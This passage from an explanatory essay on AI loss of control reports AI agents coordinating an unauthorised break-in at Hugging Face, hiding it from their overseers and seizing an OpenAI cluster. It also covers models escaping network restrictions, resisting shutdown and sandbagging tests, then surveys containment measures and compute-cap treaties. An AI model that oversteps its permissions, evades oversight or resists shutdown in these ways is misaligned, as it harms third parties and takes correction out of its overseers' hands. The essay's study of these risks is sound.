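They also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered telling a human what was happening, but METR found none that tried. OpenAI describes some agents that refused to join in. When one agent suggested emailing a stranger for access to data, another vetoed the idea as unethical. But METR concludes that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. This gives the steward's council little reason to feel safe just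 because a machine understands what people meant.

The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or infrastructure, as Omohundro's argument predicts, though an AI system sorted the motives and METR didn't check its work closely. Yet many agents risked or ended their own runs to produce information for the others. One accepted what the messages called "permadeath". They acted as though the group's success mattered more than their own survival, so switching off one of them might have met no resistance. Switching off the whole group might have met some, but nobody tried until later.

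METR's investigators spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is marked. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

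### A failure of the machines or of the fence?

A manager at the security company Forescout, writing in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, argues that people shouldn't see the incident purely as a failure of AI. Supposedly sealed environments often have a way out. This one did, and a persistent agent found it, as a human intruder might have.

OpenAI's findings partly support this. It had run the test without many of the protections it gives its public products. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is assessing its own products, and it tuned some of its monitoring with hindsight,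 but its claims make it plausible that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack.

Even with better containment, it would remain unclear why so many agents tried to escape it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried on even after the testers had told it explicitly that anything unlisted was off limits.

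AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and it cautions that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. A model that detects this may be more likely to break the rules. But the tests make it hard to blame the July attack on one peculiar research model.

### Would people notice too late?

OpenAI was slow to discover the July attack. Agents left the first message for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. By the time OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

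The next known escape, on 20 September, was much shorter. A different research model bypassed a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but people still responded slowly compared with agents, hundreds of which can join an attack within hours.

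Whether these events count as loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and that Russell says "significant loss of control events" are already happening. For some days in July, OpenAI wasn't directing or constraining its agents, because it didn't know what they were doing.

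But OpenAI could still stop the agents once it found out. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so ending the runs ended their activity, and OpenAI then cut off access to the research model. Hugging Face had already revoked the agents' access on 13 July. Some of those still running noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. None of the 2026 incidents came close to a lasting loss of control, which would require machines that could keep running on hardware their makers didn't control and defend it for as long as people tried to take it back.

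The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in February, before the July attack. It judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss of control but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models could more often tell tests from real use, so tests might not show how they would behave in real use. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

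People disagree about how much warning is left. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators gives a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. Both forecasters know the systems well, but neither forecast is based on a measured trend in how well such systems survive determined efforts to remove them.

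Reported incidents have become more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Such a count rises with the number of agents in use and with public attention, and it gives trivial and grave incidents equal weight. People can also blame rogue machines for ordinary failures. After computer failures hit American aviation and banking in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators traced the aviation failure to the installation of a router, and the bank reported a software bug.

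### Could machines improve too fast for anyone to react?

The argument is much more worrying if a system can go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, because overseers who could control it at first might soon be unable to. As Good saw, such rapid improvement could happen if machines design better machines, but it depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

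Suppose the first doubling of a system's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling lets it work twice as fast. The time for later doublings then depends on how much harder each one is than the last.

| Each doubling is | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as hard as the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| twice as hard | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
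| three times as hard | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, any number of doublings fits into two years, while in the bottom row progress slows even though the machines keep getting cleverer.

Thorstad argued in an earlier paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), that something like the bottom row is more likely. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping chip density doubling at its long-term rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to be limited by whatever people can't speed up, such as the slow physical tests that Luuk describes. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, performance has improved only linearly while the computing power used grew exponentially.

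The chip example is weaker than it looks. Density doubled roughly twenty times over the period, so each doubling was only about 15 percent harder than the one before, close to the top row. This still wouldn't produce an explosion if doubling chip density falls far short of doubling research ability, as the evidence from chess suggests. But it's unclear which scale to use for progress in chess. When a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so the same progress looks slow in ratings but explosive in odds.

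Past research can't show how quickly AI would improve if AI systems did the research themselves. The algorithmic gains that Thompson and colleagues report came while the number of people and chips devoted to AI was also growing fast, so the difficulty of each step can't be inferred from them. Thorstad is right that a sudden explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't proved it, but experience with other technologies isn't enough to rule it out.

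Even if he is right, people would mainly gain time. The July agents were far from superintelligent, and people could be alarmed by them without believing in an explosion. A steward that improves slowly can still end up running everything if the town keeps giving it more work. The council would have years to find a problem but might not want to look for one.

### The case for treating AI as normal

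In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the thinking behind the argument. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people, and people learn what needs fixing at each stage of adoption.

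Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. People dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, and their brains have hardly changed in thousands of years. A very intelligent system is dangerous only if someone gives it power or it takes some. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to concentrate on limiting what systems can do, through the audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and emergency cut-outs that engineers already use for other dangerous machines. These measures work at least partly even if nobody knows how to give a system perfect aims.

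They would think the leisure steward absurd. A machine would have to do well in smaller jobs before any town let it run the town's affairs, and one that took instructions so literally would fail in those jobs. Firms have a commercial reason to require such trials, because customers avoid products that cause disasters.

This is a good answer to the literal-minded steward, but it's less convincing for a machine that understands the rules and behaves well until a hard enough task gives it a reason not to. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed OpenAI's checks for public use, but some copies joined the July attack when they ran without the usual safeguards. The attack also began during a test inside the company, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks offered no protection.

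Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had left its own safeguards off, and that other technologies became safe through accidents, investigations and stricter rules. Bengio and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, agree that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and add that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The July attack therefore supports the remedies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it gives less reason to trust that companies in a hurry will apply them. Learning from accidents also works only if people survive them and remain in control, as they have so far.

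They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, the pharmacist keeps both her authority over the machines and her job.

### Could alignment keep pace?

Others expect machines to become very powerful but think developers will learn to align them in time. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have advantages over an AI system that no employer has over a worker. They can inspect and change every number inside it, run it thousands of times in invented situations, and adjust it directly whenever it misbehaves. Belrose and Pope add that evolution and parents shape people with much cruder methods, yet most people turn out reasonably decent.

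OpenAI's hundredfold reduction fits this hope, as does Grok 4's behaviour, since it nearly stopped resisting shutdown once its instructions were strong enough. But developers can see every number inside a system without understanding what the numbers do. They can also correct only the behaviour they notice, so a system that recognises tests could learn to behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

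OpenAI, which would benefit from sounding confident, said in 2026 that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That number is one expert's judgement, with no record of similar events to check it against.

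The most ambitious plan is to let AI do the alignment research. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a system about as good at this work as a human researcher and using it to help align more capable successors. If it worked, safety research would speed up along with everything else. But people would have to be able to trust the first system, and they would need a way to check research too long or difficult for them to follow.

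In METR's investigation, for example, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They couldn't have finished in the time they had without it. But it made mistakes they were slow to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to look again, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the action. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

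## How can a machine's intelligence be limited?

A steward that runs a whole town is hard to control because it is clever, can do almost any job, and acts without asking. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes intelligence (how well a system does a task), generality (how many kinds of task it can do), and autonomy (how independently it acts). The division comes from *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in which only a system with all three properties counts as AGI. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a system that could answer any question but never acted by itself.

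A system that lacks intelligence, generality or autonomy is usually much easier to control. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it can do little else and takes no action by itself. A robotic lawn mower acts by itself but is neither intelligent nor general. A future self-driving car might drive better than any person and still pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive.

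A capability limit can restrict a machine's autonomy, generality, or intelligence. With a limit on autonomy, a pharmacist would have a brilliant machine that only gave advice. With a limit on generality, the machine could run the pharmacy but do nothing else. With a limit on intelligence, it could do many kinds of work, but no better than a trainee.

A limit on autonomy is the easiest limit for others to undo. A user can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it carry on from one step to the next, so a company that sells a machine as an adviser can't be sure it will remain one. Bengio and colleagues report that agents are often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same models working as chatbots.

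### Stunting

Bostrom discussed limits on machine intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he divides the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups. Motivation selection tries to give the machine aims that suit people, while capability control tries to restrict what it can do. Bostrom describes four kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the machine, incentive design gives it reasons to cooperate, tripwires shut it down if it shows signs of danger, and stunting limits its intellectual faculties or its access to information.

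Developers could limit a machine's intelligence by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or withholding information about certain subjects. Bostrom thinks people must put controls in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to restrict.

It is hard to keep a very intelligent machine ignorant. Luuk cites Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence, or even from reasoning alone. Suppose the town deletes every computer manual to keep its machine pharmacist from learning about the computers it runs on. The machine could still learn something about them from how long its own calculations take. The town could hide more information, but a machine that knows almost nothing about people's lives can't advise them on their medicines.

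### Artificial stupidity

In 2018, the researchers Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed a more definite target, limiting machines to roughly human level. They call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its makers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability. After surveying the limits of human thinking, they recommended which ones designers should copy, along with limits on computing power and memory. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, treat artificial stupidity as one of two long-term approaches to AI safety. The two largely overlap in their short-term measures but differ in their lasting solutions.

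Making machines seem less clever is an old idea. In 1950, Alan Turing imagined a machine trying to pass for a person in a written conversation. When someone asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained that the machine would have to make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Chess programs also play badly on purpose so that beginners can enjoy a game.

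Limiting machines to human-level intelligence is attractive because societies have long experience of controlling people. Auditors catch fraudulent clerks and police officers catch burglars, so a machine no better than a person at fraud or burglary should be possible to catch too. The drawback is that it would also be no better than a person at medicine.

Unlike a person, a human-level machine can be copied as many times as its owner's computers can run it. None of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was superintelligent, yet about 700 of them worked together for days. A limit on each machine's intelligence would therefore have to be combined with limits on how many machines could cooperate and how fast they ran.

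Artificial stupidity is much safer when the machine lacks an ability than when it merely doesn't use it. A chess program set to play badly against a beginner can still play well, and anyone can restore its full strength by changing a setting. A machine built with too little memory to plan far ahead has no such hidden ability, although its owner could buy it more memory.

### Leaving knowledge out

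Developers can make a machine less general by controlling what it learns. Language models learn most of what they know in *pretraining*, when they process an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. If a developer removes documents about dangerous viruses from that text before pretraining, the model should know little about those viruses.

Some of the best evidence for filtering comes from a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. Someone can try to restore such knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training the finished model a little further on new text. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering made the model more than ten times as resistant to this as methods applied after pretraining did. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, so this isn't an independent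 assessment. The resistance is especially valuable in open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them and their developers can't recall them.

*Machine unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, continued until the model no longer shows that knowledge. It saves a great deal of money because the developer doesn't have to start again, but the knowledge tends to come back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which even the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning meant to undo them. By comparison, O'Brien's filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps.

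Filtering is expensive and prone to mistakes. The developer has to sort a vast number of documents in many languages, and can't tell whether the filter worked until they have trained a model. Dangerous knowledge can also be useful. A pharmacist has to know which doses kill people in order to prevent overdoses, so removing all information about poisoning, whether by filtering or unlearning, would make the machine a worse pharmacist.

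O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it came with the question, for instance through a search tool. A machine pharmacist with internet access might look up what its makers had left out.

Even perfect filtering of the training data would leave a machine with general abilities. A language model trained on nothing about viruses can still write software, make plans and persuade people. Losing control of a machine depends more on general skills like these than on knowledge of any one subject, and a model learns them from almost all of its training data. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand which kinds of ability filtering can remove.

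AlphaFold is narrow because DeepMind trained it for a single purpose on protein data. Such narrow training works for problems that people can state precisely. But the machine pharmacist has to understand an anxious customer's description of a rash. So far, developers have achieved that kind of understanding only by training on very broad data.

### Slowing the chips

A builder can also slow down the hardware without changing the model. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worry that an AI agent could tamper with software safeguards because both run on the same computer. They designed small circuits that slow a chip from within and that no software can reach.

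A chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and it keeps the ones it needs often in a small, fast store called a cache. The circuits make the cache smaller or slower to respond, or restrict how much data can move at once. A small cache badly slows a language model while it reads a prompt, because it uses the same numbers over and over. Delays slow the model more while it writes a reply, because it has to wait for new numbers at almost every step.

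Ma and Forzani measured how far performance fell when they cut each resource to one-eighth, or made the delay eight times as long:

| Restriction | While reading a prompt | While writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Slower flow of data from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous uses of shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An operator would have to combine restrictions to slow both reading and writing sharply. This would take very little extra hardware. Three of the circuits need roughly 5,000 to 11,000 extra one-bit storage cells each, and the shared-memory circuit needs none. The chip that Ma and Forzani modelled, Nvidia's A100, has 54 billion transistors. They also tested the restrictions on six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific software. Most slowed down far less than the language model, so a hospital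 that shared the chip could probably continue its other work.

The restrictions take full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, it is less than a tenth of a millisecond, though the throttle would be extremely quick either way.

All the slowdowns come from a simulation of the A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a real chip. Ma and Forzani expect similar results on newer chips, which use memory in much the same way. They also assume that neither the AI nor its user can alter the chip, and that only an authorised person can operate the throttle.

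A machine slowed by 80 percent takes five times as long to reach the same answer. That could give people time to investigate, but it doesn't make the answer less clever. Amodei's "powerful AI" would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so after such a cut it would still be 2 to 20 times as fast as a human. Its owner could also recover much of the lost speed by using five times as many chips, at least for work that divides easily into parts.

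Somebody also has to decide when to throttle, and Ma and Forzani leave detecting dangerous behaviour to others. Even a perfect throttle would not have helped during the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alarm, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

### Choosing less than the best

A slow or ignorant machine may still look for the best possible way to reach its goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her idea, gives the example of a machine whose only task is to make money on the stock market. If its makers forgot to tell it not to crash the market, it might do so when that was the most profitable option.

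Taylor's alternative is a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions someone might ordinarily take by how well they would achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction, q, and chooses one of these at random. Among these, more common actions are more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a machine has to shorten the queue at a pharmacy. A machine that looked for the best solution might hand out medicines without checking the prescriptions. A quantilizer would consider a million equally likely things that pharmacists ordinarily do. With q set at 1 in 100, it would choose at random from the 10,000 that shortened the queue most, such as opening a second counter or preparing repeat prescriptions the evening before.

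Now suppose that one of the million ordinary actions would cause serious harm. In the worst case it is also among the 10,000 best, since dangerous shortcuts often save time. The quantilizer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. More generally,

chance of harm ≤ p / q

where p is the chance that an ordinary action causes harm. The bound holds because keeping only the best fraction q can make any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. With p at one in a million, the guarantee weakens quickly as q gets smaller:

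| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of harm is at most |
|---|---|
| All actions | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1, so there is no guarantee |

In the last row, the quantilizer can choose only one action, which may be the harmful one. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes q as a setting that users could adjust to match the risk they accept, but notes that quantilizers are still theoretical.

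The bound applies to a single decision. A machine pharmacist that makes 100 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, would cause such harm about once every 100 days. A person acting in the ordinary way would cause it about once in 27 years. The town might therefore have to choose a much larger q than a single decision would suggest, and accept less improvement.

It would also have to know p. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million ordinary actions cause harm, somebody would have to watch about three million of them without seeing any harm. Even then, an action that is safe when one person takes it may be dangerous when many machines take it together. One trader can usually sell a large holding without much trouble, but a thousand machines that rank their options in the same way might all sell in the same minute and cause the crash that Taylor wanted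 to avoid.

Quantilizers give up most of what a superintelligence might offer. With q at 1 in 100, the machine does about as well as a person who made 100 attempts and kept the best one. It would almost never find a solution that no person would think of. Developers already do something similar when they have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In that case the ordinary actions are the model's answers, so the method is only as safe as the model that wrote them.

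### Too much or too little

With any of these methods, someone has to decide how severe the limit should be. In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, a participant recalls Bostrom's view that the right level of stunting is hard to find, because the machine has to be useful but unable to improve itself. The machine may find a way round a limit that is too weak, while too strong a limit reduces it to ordinary software.

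Bostrom adds that even a limit that works perfectly applies only to the machine that has it. If one builder stunts a machine so severely that it could never start an intelligence explosion, another builder can still start one with a different machine. Preventing this would take rules that bind every builder, such as a worldwide cap on computing power.

Finding the right level of intelligence is easier if people don't need one machine for everything. Bengio and colleagues point out that many people use chatbots for simple facts, summaries and ideas, which don't require the most intelligent system. They suggest matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use. A fairly simple machine could then manage the pharmacy's stock, while a more intelligent one checked for dangerous combinations of medicines but couldn't order anything.

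This arrangement also has weaknesses. A person or an agent can divide a harmful job into pieces that look innocent and give each piece to a different system, so machines that are safe separately may be unsafe together. People also need to measure a machine's abilities to tell whether it is below the limit. Bengio and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a system that recognises a test performs worse than it could. A machine above the limit might therefore appear to be below it.

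### Limiting access and knowledge instead

Luuk, who works for Pfizer, would rather limit a system's control and knowledge than its intelligence. Luuk uses "control" to mean all the actions that a system's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Restricting control also limits the system's capability, but it limits autonomy rather than intelligence.

Luuk sums up the argument in a formula:

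impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. I × K × C covers what a system achieves through new discoveries, and K × C what it achieves by following known procedures. C by itself covers what anyone could do with the same access. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

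To show that intelligence needs knowledge, Luuk asks why Archimedes, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, didn't discover relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus and two thousand years of observations, and thinking alone could not have replaced them. Testing ideas also takes time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

These examples are persuasive, but the formula adds little to them. It can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + I × K), so halving control always halves the impact. Removing all the intelligence from a system with the maximum score on every factor reduces its impact only from 3 to 2. The formula therefore makes control more important than intelligence by construction. Luuk chose it for its simplicity and says that it isn't a calibrated law.

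### How much does intelligence speed things up?

Luuk makes a more detailed argument using a simulated researcher that tests one idea after another. Its ability, b, is the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise, it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, its next test succeeds with probability b + (1 − b) × r.

Take one researcher with an ability of 0.9 and another with 0.1, and suppose one idea in ten is productive. The cleverer one finds its next productive idea faster by a factor of

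(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

If only one idea in a hundred is productive, the factor rises to about 8.3, because knowing which ideas to skip is more valuable. The factor can never exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is. If every idea is productive, intelligence gives no advantage.

The ceiling of 9 depends on giving the weaker researcher an ability of 0.1. With 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and nobody knows what number would describe a human scientist. The formula also assumes that both researchers take equally long over each test. A machine that thought faster or ran many tests at once could have a larger advantage, although Luuk replies that running tests at once doesn't help when each depends on the previous result.

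Luuk then adds compulsory approvals to the simulation, so that some important steps take much longer than usual. In the digital case an approval makes a step take 20 times as long, and in the physical case 5 times. The table shows the average time that each researcher needed to make all the progress it could:

| | Ability 0.9 | Ability 0.1 | Speed-up from intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 10.5 | 90.3 | 8.6 times |
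| Digital, with approvals | 51.5 | 146 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 979 | 8,753 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 1,846 | 10,093 | 5.5 times |

In the digital case, approvals reduce the advantage of intelligence from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The cleverer researcher wastes little time on bad ideas, so it spends most of its time waiting for permission. Luuk concludes that approvals restrain the most intelligent systems most, and that restricting control is the main way to keep them safe.

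The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. People trying to stop a dangerous machine care about how much time they have, and they can't work that out from its lead over a less intelligent machine. In the digital case, approvals lengthen the cleverer researcher's work from 10.5 to 51.5 units of time, but lowering its ability to 0.1 lengthens the work to 90.3. In the physical case, approvals less than double the time, while lower ability makes it almost nine times as long. Lower ability slowed progress in every scenario Luuk tried, including the easiest, where the time rose from 12.2 to 22 units.

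This doesn't prove that limiting intelligence works better, because the result depends on how long the approvals take. If the approvals had taken about twice as long in the digital case, they would have slowed the cleverer researcher roughly as much as the lower ability did. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. It leaves out, for example, competition between builders and discoveries that come from reasoning alone.

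### Could people rely on approvals?

Luuk recognises that limiting intelligence delays progress but considers it the weaker remedy. If a machine is improving very fast, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, so people must have contained it beforehand. If it is improving slowly, restrictions on access and knowledge also have time to work. A less intelligent machine can still do harm if it has dangerous instructions and the access to carry them out.

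The point about fast improvement is a good argument against waiting until a machine is running to limit its intelligence. It is a much weaker argument against limits that builders impose from the start, such as filtered training data, because those are also in place before the machine runs. Builders can also combine measures. In both the digital and the physical case, approvals together with an ability of 0.1 slowed the simulated researcher more than either did alone.

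Luuk's own recommendations are mostly familiar principles of good oversight. AI systems should give advice by default and need explicit approval before they act. No single person should be able to authorise a critical action, and each system should have only the access its job requires. Important knowledge should be divided so that a system that obtains one part doesn't have the rest. In the pharmacy, the machine could prepare an order for morphine, but two people would have to approve it, and the machine would have no information about how the wholesaler checks their identities.

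Luuk acknowledges that these rules protect people least in purely digital settings. A machine can test ideas there in moments, and it may be able to transfer money or reconfigure a data centre before anyone responds. Luuk therefore wants to put "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring somebody to turn a physical key before a critical action. This slows down honest work too, and Luuk expects companies to face commercial pressure to remove such delays.

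A sufficiently clever machine might also get round the rules. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting control is futile in the end and only alignment can keep people safe. But Luuk doubts that superintelligence alone would be enough, since the machine would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before people responded. OpenAI's agents met all these conditions in July, although many of the company's usual protections were missing.

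Approvals also require people who understand what they are approving. If the machine pharmacist sends 300 requests a day, the people responsible may soon sign them without reading them. If it proposes a treatment that no doctor could have devised, they may read the request carefully and still not know whether the treatment is safe.

One possible answer from Bengio and colleagues is to have a second AI system check the proposals. This "Scientist AI" could be highly intelligent and general but would have no autonomy. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would break the safety rules, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. Some versions might have a mathematical limit on how often they could be wrong, but current methods can't provide strong assurances of this kind for the most capable systems.

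## Could the world enforce a cap on machine intelligence?

If one company makes its machine pharmacist wait for approvals, a rival can sell one that doesn't, and many pharmacies will probably prefer the faster machine. Countries face the same problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

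The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said much the same at the 2026 World Economic Forum. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that they favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Most proposals for such an agreement rely on a *compute cap*, a legal limit on the compute used to train or run an AI system.

### Why limit compute?

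Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do. But nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, and once a dangerous system exists, somebody may use or steal it. A developer can work out the compute in advance. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can check that figure against the number of chips the developer has and how long they run.

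Chips are also much easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Governments could track nearly all new AI chips by watching a few companies, although China is building its own supply chain.

However, compute measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre, whose essay the Singapore Consensus drew on, calls it a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A harmless weather model may take far more compute to train than a model with expert knowledge of viruses.

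### Three proposals

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) is one of the first draft treaties of this kind. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, limits how fast a system may run as well as how much compute goes into it. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the three.

| | Miotti | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
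|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ban above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP, for everything that goes into an output | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones |
| Cap on running speed | None | 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
| Lighter duties above | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^22 FLOP |
| Other restrictions | Bans AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they need | Heavy liability for AGI | Bans superintelligence and some research |
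| Verification | Countries report their own hardware until they set up an agency | Security features built into chips | Inspectors, chip registers and intelligence services |
| Penalty | None fixed, but countries report suspects to the UN Security Council | Lawsuits, court orders and withheld licences | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the other two because he uses it only as a backstop against superintelligence. He set it above the compute of any system that existed when he wrote. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is also generous. It equals the computing power of 100 to 100,000 human brains, by Restrepo's rough estimate.

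Aguirre relies on liability to discourage AGI. If a system is highly intelligent, general and autonomous, everyone responsible for it would have to pay for any harm it does, even if nobody was careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system lacks one of the three properties or is safe enough. The maker of a machine that could only run a pharmacy would therefore face only ordinary liability. A company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the company and the courts, and Aguirre admits that liability isn't the right way to prevent a very large disaster. Aguirre wants licensing to follow.

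Miotti and MIRI's team chose the same cap but treat existing models differently. Miotti's treaty forbids countries to possess or use models above the cap. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which had already passed 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, partly because anyone could already download many of them. It would forbid only new models above that level and large improvements to the old ones.

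The first cap could be national. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom impose national caps immediately, and that the first country to adopt the whole scheme then draft a treaty for the rest. This would let governments test the rules sooner, but the first countries to act would be held back while their rivals carried on.

### Tracking the chips

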